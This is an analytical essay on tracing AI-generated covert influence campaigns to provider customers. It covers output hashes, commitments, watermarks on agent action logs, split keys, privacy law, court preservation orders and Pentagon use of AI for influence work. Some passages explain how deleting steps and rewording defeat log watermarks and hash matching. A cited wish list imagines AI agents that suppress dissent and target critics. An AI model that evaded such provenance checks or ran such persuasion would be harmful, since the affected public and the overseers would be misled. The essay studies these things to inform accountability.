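The forty fake residents might never trigger an alert. Anthropic's examples of signals are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. It may look for others, but it doesn't mention covert persuasion. OpenAI doesn't mention persuasion in its announcement either, but it does mention people who coordinate across accounts, as influence operators often do. The check for stolen credentials could still help with attribution indirectly, by showing that a thief used an account and sparing its owner a false accusation.

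The 30-day rule was also probably never very important for catching influence operations. It applied only to covered models, the first of which came out in June, so any of the nine operations in Anthropic's September report that the company stopped before June must have used models the rule didn't cover. Writing short comments doesn't require such capable models anyway.

Not every content shop can get these privacy protections. Axios reports that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers. A small operator with a personal subscription therefore leaves an ordinary log. Larger agencies can avoid leaving one, and so can some operators who use another company's product, because Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer zero data retention on covered models to their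 own eligible business customers.

### Keeping fingerprints instead of text

A provider could keep evidence of what a customer generated without keeping readable text. The simplest way is to store a hash of each output with the account and the time, then delete the output. If the hash of the journalist's article matched a stored hash, that would be very strong evidence that the model gave that exact text to that account at that time. The provider could find the match without reading anyone else's work.

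But hashes hide predictable text badly. Suppose a bank has a model write "Our offer is $41.50 a share". Someone who obtained the hash could try every price up to $1,000, about 100,000 guesses, in well under a second. The provider can prevent this by mixing a secret key $k$ into the hash of the text $m$:

$$h = H(k, m)$$

A thief who steals the hashes but not the key can no longer test guesses. The provider still can, because it needs the key to look up the journalist's article. Alternatively, the customer could add its own random number $r$ to each output and send the provider only $c = H(r, m)$, which cryptographers call a commitment. The provider learns nothing from $c$, and the customer can't later pretend the text was different. But the provider can't look up the article unless the customer reveals $r$.

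Refining the formula can't remove this trade-off, because a provider that can recognise a published text as a customer's without that customer's help can also test guesses about what the customer wrote. Limits on who may run a search, and how often, can make this ability safer but can't remove it.

The provider might also be tempted to alter its records. It could guard against that suspicion with a Merkle tree, which hashes the day's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The provider publishes this final hash. If anyone later changes, adds or removes an entry, the recomputed hash won't match the published one. To prove that an entry was among a million others, the provider needs to reveal only about 20 hashes, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million entries to one. This would stop a provider from inventing a match after a politician asked for one,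 though it wouldn't rule out an innocent match with text someone had pasted into a prompt.

Any edit changes the hash of a whole text, so the provider could instead hash every overlapping run of eight words. A 500-word article has 493 such runs, and changing one word in the middle affects only eight of them. But anyone with the key who knew seven consecutive words could rebuild the article by trying every word in the dictionary as the eighth, finding the hash that matched, and moving along one word at a time. Contracts often begin with standard phrases, so those seven words might be easy to guess. Keeping only a random sixteenth of the hashes would interrupt this process and still leave about 30 for matching. Thorough rewording would prevent a match whether the provider kept all the hashes or only a sample.

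### Logs that customers hold but cannot rewrite

A provider could leave the text with the customer and keep only the commitments. If a court later asked for the output from 14:02 on 1 March, the customer would hand over the text and its random number. An expert could check them against the provider's commitment, so the customer couldn't substitute a harmless press release. The customer could claim to have lost the record, but the gap would be obvious, and a contract or a law could penalise the loss. The method doesn't help the journalist find the right customer, so it is useful mainly when investigators already have a suspect.

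Giving the customer a log signed by the provider would achieve less. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a reseller that stores the logs of another company's AI agent and wants to hide where the agent came from. A signature can show that nobody has changed a log, but the reseller can remove the signature and pass on an edited version. The provider has to keep its own record, such as a commitment, to notice what is missing.

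Gao and colleagues propose putting the evidence in the agent's behaviour. When an agent could reasonably take any of several actions, a secret key influences which one it picks. A second key determines where the system adds a redundant record to the log. The pattern in the agent's choices was still detectable after the researchers deleted 70% of the log's steps, and the pattern in the added records survived any amount of rewording. Combining deletion with rewording largely defeats the method, though the researchers argue that this would also ruin the reseller's service.

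Marking an agent's sequence of actions could help establish which provider's agent ran an influence campaign for several days. The marks wouldn't identify the customer, because they show only that the provider's agent produced the log. This method also couldn't trace the *Valley Courier* article by itself, because a single piece of text contains no sequence of actions to mark.

### Keys that no one can use alone

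Splitting the encryption key would let the text be kept without giving one party control of it. OpenAI has partly done this. Convective reports that when a customer turns on its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the records in the customer's storage. But a guilty customer could refuse to help decrypt them.

A third key holder would get around a refusal. In a two-of-three scheme, the customer, the provider and an independent trustee each hold a share of the key, and any two can unlock the text. The mathematics is the same as drawing a line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the line

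$$y = 7 + 3x$$

passes through the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Each party gets one point. Two points determine the line, which meets the vertical axis at 7, while many different lines pass through any single point. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one share reveals nothing at all.

With such a scheme, the provider and trustee could together open the content shop's records without its consent, but neither could do so alone. They could then read what the model wrote and use a commitment made at the time of generation to check that nobody had altered it since. The scheme would still depend on the trustee's independence and on clear rules about when the trustee should agree to open a record. Many banks would presumably object to a third key holder, because they only recently persuaded Anthropic to let them keep the keys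 themselves.

Even an honest trustee might have to unlock thousands of customers' records to find the one article the journalist asked about. Confidential computing might let a program search those records without anyone reading them. The program would run in a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into. It could decrypt the records there, compare them with the article, and output only an account number or "no match". Customers could use remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware, to confirm which program was running before they released their keys.

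*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that such tools can support safety checks without making routine human access the default. It also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because attestation can prove that a provider has replaced the program but not whether the new one is acceptable. A program that finds the *Valley Courier* article could just as easily find an anonymous letter criticising the mine, so customers would want to know which texts the provider had agreed to search for.

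## What would attribution do to privacy and anonymous speech?

Suppose a technician at the laboratory that tests the mine's groundwater finds that her employer has left several bad samples out of its report. She writes a 400-word letter to the council and the local newspaper, but doesn't sign it because she would lose her job if she were identified. Colleagues might recognise her style, so she has a model rewrite the letter in plain, neutral English. When the newspaper prints it, the mining company calls it a fake by paid opponents and asks the model's provider which customer generated it.

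The company could be right, and the letter itself doesn't settle the matter. The provider would use the same tools on the letter as on the two hundred comments, and they would work better:

1. The letter is long, recent and unedited, so a log search would probably find one clear match. A short comment might match several innocent customers' text.
2. A customer watermark, if the provider used one, would have about 530 tokens to work with instead of 40.
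3. The account is a personal subscription in the technician's own name, paid for with her own card.
4. There is no PR firm or content shop in between. She is both the customer and the person who wanted the letter written, so the trace ends with her.

A trace of the comments would probably stop at the content shop. The shop also knows how to avoid being traced by rotating accounts or running an open-weight model, while someone writing one anonymous letter may not think to do either. Fu and Russell acknowledge the danger that when people have a model rephrase a text to stay anonymous, a customer watermark could lead back to their account.

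Song and Shahabi propose disregarding output that the prompt largely determined. This would protect the technician if the model had only corrected her grammar, but it might not protect her because she asked for a rewrite.

Dissidents who use a model to translate a leaflet face the same risk, and some of them also run covert campaigns. Anthropic's list of influence operations includes one by an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Anthropic can enforce its rules by closing the movement's accounts, but a list of the account holders would be valuable to the Iranian government.

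### Anonymous leaflets and paid campaigns

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She had written them on her home computer and paid a printer for extra copies. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state's elections commission fined her $100 under a law that required election literature to carry the name and address of whoever was responsible for it. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

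Ohio argued that voters needed to know who was speaking and that requiring names discouraged fraud. The Court answered that readers learn very little from the name of a private citizen they have never heard of, and that Ohio already had laws against false statements in elections.

The Court has been much more willing to accept financial disclosure rules. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it upheld requirements to report campaign contributions and spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed companies to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices still upheld rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves, because voters can weigh a message better if they know who paid for it. A group can win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that disclosure would expose its supporters to threats or harassment.

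The mining campaign looks more like lobbying than an election advert. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to report their clients, reasoning that Congress needed to know who was hiring people to influence it and how much they were spending. A council deciding on a mining permit needs much the same information.

Paid covert persuasion therefore falls between the two lines of cases. The forty residents are pseudonyms, but McIntyre also used a pseudonym, and its plural form suggested a group although she had written the leaflet herself. However, she was expressing her own views, while the mining company pays other people to pretend to express theirs. American courts would probably accept a carefully written law that required the company to disclose what it paid.

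Courts would probably be more suspicious of a law that made every model user traceable in order to find the few who are paid. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their major donors' names in confidence. One reason was that California collected the names from every charity but seldom used them to start an investigation.

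Payment distinguishes the mining company from McIntyre, but the provider can't see it. Someone would have to identify the author before learning whether the author should have stayed anonymous. The First Amendment also restrains only governments, so it doesn't stop a provider from tracing a customer on its own initiative.

### What European law lets a provider keep

The GDPR applies to private companies, so a provider needs a legal basis for keeping any log that relates to an identifiable person. Most of the available bases fit attribution badly. Consent is a weak basis because users can withdraw it and the other people they mention in prompts never gave it. A contract with the user can also be a basis, but a contract to answer prompts hardly requires the provider to trace the answers later. A legal obligation would be a basis if a law required logs for attribution, but the AI Act's marking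 rules don't.

That leaves "legitimate interests", under which the provider must identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the interest outweighs the harm to the people concerned. Stopping abuse of its own service is a good candidate, while helping a mining company find a critic is a much weaker one.

The GDPR gives political text extra protection. It forbids processing data that reveal a person's political opinions unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. The exception for legal claims might cover a particular lawsuit, but probably not a store of everyone's political writing kept in case somebody sues.

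Three GDPR principles limit what the provider can do even with a legal basis. Data minimisation lets it keep only what its purpose requires, so it would struggle to justify keeping the full text if account details and a keyed hash would do. Storage limitation requires it to delete the data once they are no longer needed for that purpose, though the GDPR sets no fixed period. Purpose limitation means that if it collected logs to catch abuse, it can't freely reuse them for an incompatible purpose, such as identifying who wrote unwelcome letters.

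A law requiring providers to keep everyone's prompts would have to withstand review by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2014 the court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years, even though the records excluded what people had said. A law on prompts would go further, because prompts are themselves content. In 2024 the court accepted the general storage of internet addresses to identify suspected copyright infringers, provided that companies kept them separate from other data that could reveal people's private lives. The court is therefore more likely to accept a list linking account numbers to names than a store of prompts.

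In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case in which Austrian courts had ordered the publisher of the newspaper *Der Standard* to reveal who had posted anonymous comments about politicians on its website. The court found a violation of free expression because the Austrian courts had not weighed the commenters' anonymity against the politicians' interests, though it did not say that anonymity must always prevail.

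### What happened once the logs existed

A court can order a provider to keep text it has promised to delete. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would normally have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). She wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. In June, Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright.

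The order covered the chats of ordinary ChatGPT users, including chats they had deleted, and the data of businesses using the API without zero data retention (ZDR), but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI was still storing some data from April to September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the agreement ending the duty did not require OpenAI to keep older data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. If the technician lived in Ohio, wrote her letter in June 2025 and deleted it the same evening, OpenAI could still have held a copy months later, though only a small legal and security team could have opened it.

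The publishers also sought users' chats, and in January 2026 Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the material, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports. OpenAI had objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, on the publishers' own figures, no more than 0.006% of the sample, or about 1,200 conversations, might show ChatGPT reciting their articles. Nearly all the others belonged to people with no part in the dispute. Even with names removed, a chat containing a letter about the user's own workplace could still identify her.

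In July 2026 the publishers asked for penalties, accusing OpenAI of deleting chats and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). If the publishers are right, OpenAI may already have much of what it needs to search its logs for a published text.

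Police have traced at least one ChatGPT user through his prompts and the responses he received. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. The suspected administrator of child abuse websites told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. Investigators didn't know who he was, so they obtained a warrant for the account behind those exchanges, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn thinks the warrant was properly limited because only one account was likely to have entered a specific prompt and received two long, specific responses.

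Broader requests are the concern, because a warrant for everyone who asked a model for "comments against the mine" would catch campaigners, students and the technician. Google has received similarly broad requests in the form of geofence warrants, which demand data on every phone near a place at a certain time. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, reports that these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

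In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a search when they obtain someone's phone location history from Google. The vote was six to three, and the majority rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the Court left lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. The law on searching everyone's prompts for a phrase is therefore unsettled.

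Pfefferkorn argues that a separate federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, already requires a warrant for prompts and outputs. Account details have less protection, and OpenAI says officials can request names, email addresses and payment information with a subpoena. If a customer watermark let someone read an account number directly from the technician's letter, officials might need only a subpoena to get her name.

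Government requests to OpenAI have grown quickly. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives the figures for late 2024, a later edition gives those for late 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the newest.

| Requests to OpenAI | Account details | Prompts and outputs | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
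| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half, which is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for prompts and outputs, affecting 84 accounts. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the same six months lists 22 requests for content or account details, nine of which led to disclosure.

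These figures don't show how many requests began with a text whose author was unknown. American companies may report national security demands only in broad ranges, such as the 0 to 249 that OpenAI reported for late 2025. The figures also exclude cases that a company itself reports to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), more than the number of government requests for prompts and outputs in the first half of the year.

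### Yellow dots and stored passports

Manufacturers of colour laser printers built an attribution system decades ago. Xerox developed a hidden code in the 1980s to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to counterfeit banknotes. The machine repeats a pattern of tiny yellow dots, almost invisible on white paper, across each page.

In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, decoded the dot patterns printed by Xerox's DocuColor printers. Each pattern is a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that encodes the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing in binary.

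Before then, only the manufacturers and the authorities they helped, such as the US Secret Service, were known to be able to read the dots. Afterwards, anyone with a blue light and a magnifying glass could read them on those models. The serial number alone doesn't identify anyone, but a sales or service record might link it to a person.

The EFF objected that companies had not told buyers about the tracking dots their printers added to pages, and said it knew of no law limiting what officials could do with them. Printers added the dots to dissidents' leaflets as well as forged banknotes. In 2008 the EU's justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, said that tracing people through printed pages could violate their right to privacy.

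The best-known leak involving the dots is less clear-cut than people often suggest, because investigators may not have needed them to find the source. In 2017 *The Intercept* published a scan of a secret report leaked by Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, and outsiders soon read a serial number and a printing time from the yellow dots. But according to the FBI, six people had printed the report, and Winner had emailed *The Intercept* from her work computer. In 2018, researchers in Dresden released software that hides the code by adding more dots.

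A customer watermark would require the provider to mark everyone's text to trace a few people's, which is what critics disliked most about the dots. Outsiders couldn't read the watermark without the keys, which is an improvement on the dots, but the public also couldn't check what it recorded.

Identity checks would add a more dangerous set of records. The technician could have opened her account with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card, but an identity check would have required her real passport. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor that handled appeals over age checks. Unlike a stolen password, a face or date of birth can't be changed. A provider could delete the images after checking them and keep only the legal name. If it deleted the name as well, a thief would get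 little, but the provider could no longer identify the account holder.

### Is it better to trace one text than to monitor everyone?

People who value anonymity have their own reason to want covert campaigns exposed. The miner's daughter who comments under a pseudonym needs the council to believe she is a real person. If councillors learn that a content shop wrote forty unsigned comments, they may ignore hers too.

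Fu and Russell suggest that customer watermarks could reduce surveillance, because a provider could find and close spam accounts by examining only text that had already attracted suspicion, without monitoring every customer's requests. Whether this is less intrusive depends on how the provider traces the text.

| | Scanning all prompts for abuse | Searching logs for one text | Testing one text for customer marks |
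|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider must keep | Possibly only what it flags | Everyone's text, until it expires | Everyone's keys, but no text |
| Whose writing a program examines | Everyone's | Everyone's, within the retention window | Only the published text |
| How long an author is traceable | Until the provider deletes the flagged record | Until the log entry expires | As long as the text and the key survive |
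| Who decides what to look for | The provider | Whoever submits the text | Whoever submits the text |

The argument mostly fails for logs, because the provider has to store everyone's writing and search all of it to find one author. Even if each of the 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed had used 1,000 accounts, they would total 30,000 accounts on a service with around 800 million weekly users in late 2025. A log kept only for attribution would hold the writing of more than 25,000 uninvolved people for each account used in an operation.

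The argument is much stronger for watermarks, because nobody has to read or keep the technician's other conversations. But a watermark in her letter could still identify her in ten years unless the provider had destroyed its old keys, whereas a 30-day log could trace the letter for only a month.

Tracing also seems unlikely to replace monitoring. Providers would still scan prompts for cyberattacks and child abuse material. Investigators would also lose their best evidence about clients if providers stopped reading prompts. The realistic choice is between monitoring alone and monitoring with tracing.

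Some people will write less freely if tracing is possible, even if it rarely happens. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, although reading them was legal. He studied reading under mass surveillance, so his findings don't show how many anonymous authors a watermark would deter, but the technician has more to lose than a Wikipedia reader.

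A mistaken disclosure is also harder to undo than a mistaken account ban. Anthropic can restore a banned account, and its *Transparency Hub* reports 42,000 successful appeals against bans in the first half of 2026. If a provider names the technician because it believed the mining company, an appeal can't restore her anonymity.

She became a suspect only because the company complained. No complaint is needed to suspect the forty residents, because a social network can see that one operator controls their accounts before anyone asks a provider for a name.

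## What about governments whose influence work is lawful and secret?

Social networks have also removed fake accounts linked to the American government. In August 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the analysis firm Graphika published "Unheard Voice", a study of well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had taken down for manipulation. The operators, whom the researchers linked to the Pentagon, had used AI-generated profile photos, front media outlets and coordinated tweets to spread pro-Western messages in the Middle East and Central Asia.

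In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026), who co-wrote the 2022 study, recalls that hardly anyone engaged with the posts and that some of them spread wild rumours, such as a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. A month after the study appeared, *The Washington Post* reported that a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, had ordered military commands to review their online influence work. One concern was that fake personas could damage American credibility even when the messages were true.

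The accounts broke the networks' rules but not necessarily American law, which lets the government hide its role in much of its influence work abroad. A system that can trace covert persuasion to a customer would expose lawful secret work as readily as any other kind, unless someone builds in an exemption.

### What American law allows

Suppose the copper mine is in Latin America, a Chinese company wants the permit, and a contractor for the US military invents forty residents who oppose the mine. The campaign would mislead the council as badly as before, but it could be lawful in the United States.

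The rules depend on whether the campaign counts as covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines this as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the American role. The CIA usually carries it out. The president must first sign a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can approve the action first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding must list the agencies involved and disclose whether anyone outside the government and its contractors will play a significant part.

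The definition leaves out "traditional" military activities. The armed forces have long tried to sway foreign audiences through psychological operations, now called military information support operations (MISO). Whether a secret social media campaign in peacetime counted as traditional was open to dispute until Congress declared in December 2019 that it did.

Chesney (2019), in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, explains that this moved what was really covert action out of the covert action rules. The new law calls such operations "clandestine", a word that used to describe operations meant to go unnoticed. It now also covers visible operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge. The military may run them to defend the United States, its allies or its "interests", even far from any fighting. Congress did not specify how serious a threat must be, so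 a Chinese copper mine might count as one.

Chesney thought Congress had probably made a mistake by requiring only quarterly briefings on these operations. In December 2022, four months after "Unheard Voice", Congress added a requirement that the Pentagon notify it in writing within 48 hours of carrying out a new MISO plan. The notice must describe the target audience, the tactics, the people involved, the cost and the expected duration.

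| | Covert action | Clandestine military influence work |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | The president, in a finding | The president or the Secretary of Defense; a senior commander approves each plan |
| When Congress learns of it | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours after a new plan takes effect, and in quarterly briefings |
| Who in Congress is told | The intelligence committees, or in extraordinary circumstances only a few leaders | The armed services and appropriations committees |
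| Limit at home | No action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media | No spending on operations designed to influence American politics, opinions, policies or media made for Americans |

Both domestic limits depend on the operation's purpose, so a Spanish comment written for the council might reach readers in Miami without breaking either rule. The Pentagon's adviser on information operations must manage the risk of such spillover. According to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, the same official sets standards for when the department attributes or acknowledges its own operations.

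None of this makes the campaign lawful in the council's country or obliges a private company to help. Twitter and Meta could remove the Pentagon-linked accounts without deciding whether anyone had authorised them.

### From fake personas to paid adverts

The Pentagon's methods seem to have changed since the review. In April 2026, Sam Biddle of *The Intercept* identified two Pentagon-linked news sites, in Arabic and Farsi, that launched in 2023. DiResta followed the technical traces and confirmed a network of seven sites, which also publish in Russian, Spanish, Korean and other languages.

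The sites appear to descend from a Special Operations Command programme that began around 2008. Its early sites named their military sponsor. The two that Biddle found describe themselves only as the product of a media organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government", and their social media profiles had no disclosure. They are therefore partly covert, like the group in the mining example that declares the company's money in a filing nobody reads.

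DiResta found no sign of fake personas promoting the new sites, but somebody seems to have bought their audience. Posts from the sites' main accounts on X had more than 67 million views, of which over 56 million went to *Entorno Diario*, a site about China's role in Latin America. Its Spanish account got those views from 227 posts, while its English account got 2,426 views from 135 posts of similar material.

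The best evidence of who was behind the network came from Google's public archive of adverts, which lists General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran the original programme, as the advertiser for all seven sites. DiResta cautions that this doesn't prove who assigned the work or controlled the articles. Public records therefore identified the contractor without any help from an AI company, but not the office that gave the orders.

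*Entorno Diario* also shows why checking facts is no substitute for knowing the sponsor. DiResta examined 42 of its promoted articles and found only one major factual error, a confusion between a Colombian gang and a Mexican one. The bias was in the choice of stories. About 70% of the 553 pages DiResta recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to portray its involvement in the region favourably.

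Twenty-four readers were suspicious enough to ask Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check *Entorno Diario*'s posts. Grok assessed the claims, but in the replies DiResta reviewed, it never identified any of the network's sites as American-funded. One reader of the Arabic site suspected Israel. DiResta found only one reader across the network who correctly named the US government as the funder.

The known use of AI in this network is small. At least one of the sites had an AI-generated newsreader on Instagram. But The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* describes a much more ambitious Special Operations Command wish list for the next five to seven years. The command wanted teams of AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would read online discussion, reply to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material for friendly messages to cite. They would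 also gather information about people who tried to discredit those messages and use it to target those people individually. Planners would first test campaigns on simulated societies.

A wish list doesn't show that the command has bought or used such a system. Its spokesperson told *The Intercept* that humans oversee its AI tools and that its operations do not target the American public.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published a study in 2025 on how the Pentagon could acquire generative AI for influence work. William Marcellino, a RAND researcher, told *The Intercept* that China and Russia already run AI-assisted campaigns and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replied that a defensive system can do everything an offensive one can. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, doubted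 it would work, because a model asked about a country its user barely understands will tend to confirm what the user already believes.

### What the companies' contracts allow

In 2024, Anthropic relaxed its rules for selected government agencies, mainly to allow lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. These agencies could use Claude to identify another country's covert influence campaign, but Anthropic still banned them from using it to run disinformation campaigns of their own.

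Even the ordinary ban may not have covered lawful government influence work. An archived version of Anthropic's policy forbade fake personas that mislead people about where content came from "without consent or legal right". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the 2019 statute provides that right.

By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that they permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. That month Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

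Neither of these concerns persuasion. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would have given up its ban on disinformation, but the ban was not one of the restrictions over which the company was prepared to lose the contract. An "any lawful use" clause would override such a ban, because secret influence work abroad can be lawful.

Hegseth's response to the refusal shows what a provider risks by setting conditions. He designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred it from defence work. On 27 August, the California court set aside one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the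 case. Morse argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The appeals court majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, if it might manipulate its product in a way that stops the product working. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A provider that insisted on keeping logs of secret work might be in a weaker position than Anthropic. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes the law's list of threats, which includes the risk that someone will "extract data" from a government system. The Pentagon could argue that keeping a log of secret prompts counts as extracting data.

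Anthropic's competitors have been more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's published terms allow all lawful purposes. Its stated limits cover domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but not covert persuasion abroad. According to press reports, Google and xAI accepted similar "lawful use" terms for classified work. The full contracts are not public and may contain other limits.

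### What a provider can see on a classified network

A provider can usually see very little of how a government uses its model. Anthropic supplies a version of its model called Claude Gov to the Pentagon or to a contractor, which runs it on the government's systems. The California court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once it is running. The government's lawyers had backed away from an earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door.

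The software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy is therefore only a contractual promise. If a military unit used Claude Gov to write comments posing as forty residents, Anthropic would have no log to search and couldn't investigate the account, even if a journalist supplied all two hundred comments.

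The company can influence the model only before delivery. It could try to train in a hidden mark that identifies the customer, but government testers examine each new model before approving it. A hidden mark that could expose military operations would look much like the back door the Pentagon had worried about.

So a provider has to learn about secret uses from other people. Bot Mutiny cites press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and its chief executive told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. The Pentagon still listed Anthropic's question to Palantir among its reasons for distrusting the company. Other companies have presumably noticed that even asking about a use can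 harm them.

OpenAI has described a different arrangement, in which its models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems it operates, with security-cleared staff involved. That could give OpenAI a better view than Anthropic had. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was not a neutral judge, but outsiders cannot determine whether he was right.

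Some government work happens outside classified networks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. If a contractor used an ordinary account to write articles for a Pentagon-linked site, the provider would log that use as it would any other customer's. The provider might not know the contractor was working for the government, and its investigators could ban the account and publish a report about it before anyone told them.

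### The case for secrecy

A log of secret influence work would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The prompts could reveal whom the military wants to influence, what it knows about them and what it plans to do next, and might name local people who help. DiResta suggests that some writers for the Pentagon-linked sites may use pseudonyms for their own safety. One of the sites, *Kontur Novosti*, publishes anti-Kremlin articles in Russian and has advertised to readers near the front line in Ukraine, where someone could be killed if their name leaked.

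A per-customer watermark would create a different danger. A thief who stole the military's key could test every article on the internet and find all the published operations at once, but would learn nothing about the military's plans. The thief could keep finding newly published operations until the military noticed the theft and changed the key.

An attribution service could leak secrets without being hacked. Suppose a Russian officer, posing as a researcher, sends a provider a thousand news articles and asks which customers produced them. If the provider refuses only when the customer is a secret agency, every refusal exposes an operation. American agencies handle similar requests by refusing to confirm or deny anything, but this works only if they give the same answer when they have nothing to hide. A provider would likewise have to refuse many ordinary requests to protect a few secret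 operations.

The problem disappears if the provider never had the text. It can then truthfully report that it found no match, which gives nothing away.

### The case against an exemption

Every government can call its own propaganda legitimate. Anthropic has traced operations to Emirati officials, Iranian state institutions and Russian state media, and their governments presumably considered the work lawful. An exemption for "lawful government influence work" would protect all of these operations.

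A provider could limit the exemption to governments that answer to an elected legislature. The difference is real, since the Pentagon has to report its plans to Congress and the Iranian institutions face no comparable check. But Congress represents Americans, and these operations deceive people elsewhere. In 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had secretly run a social media campaign in Asia that called a Chinese Covid vaccine fake. The World Health Organization considered the vaccine safe and effective. Even if the campaign was legal under American law, a reader who believed it could have gone without protection in a pandemic.

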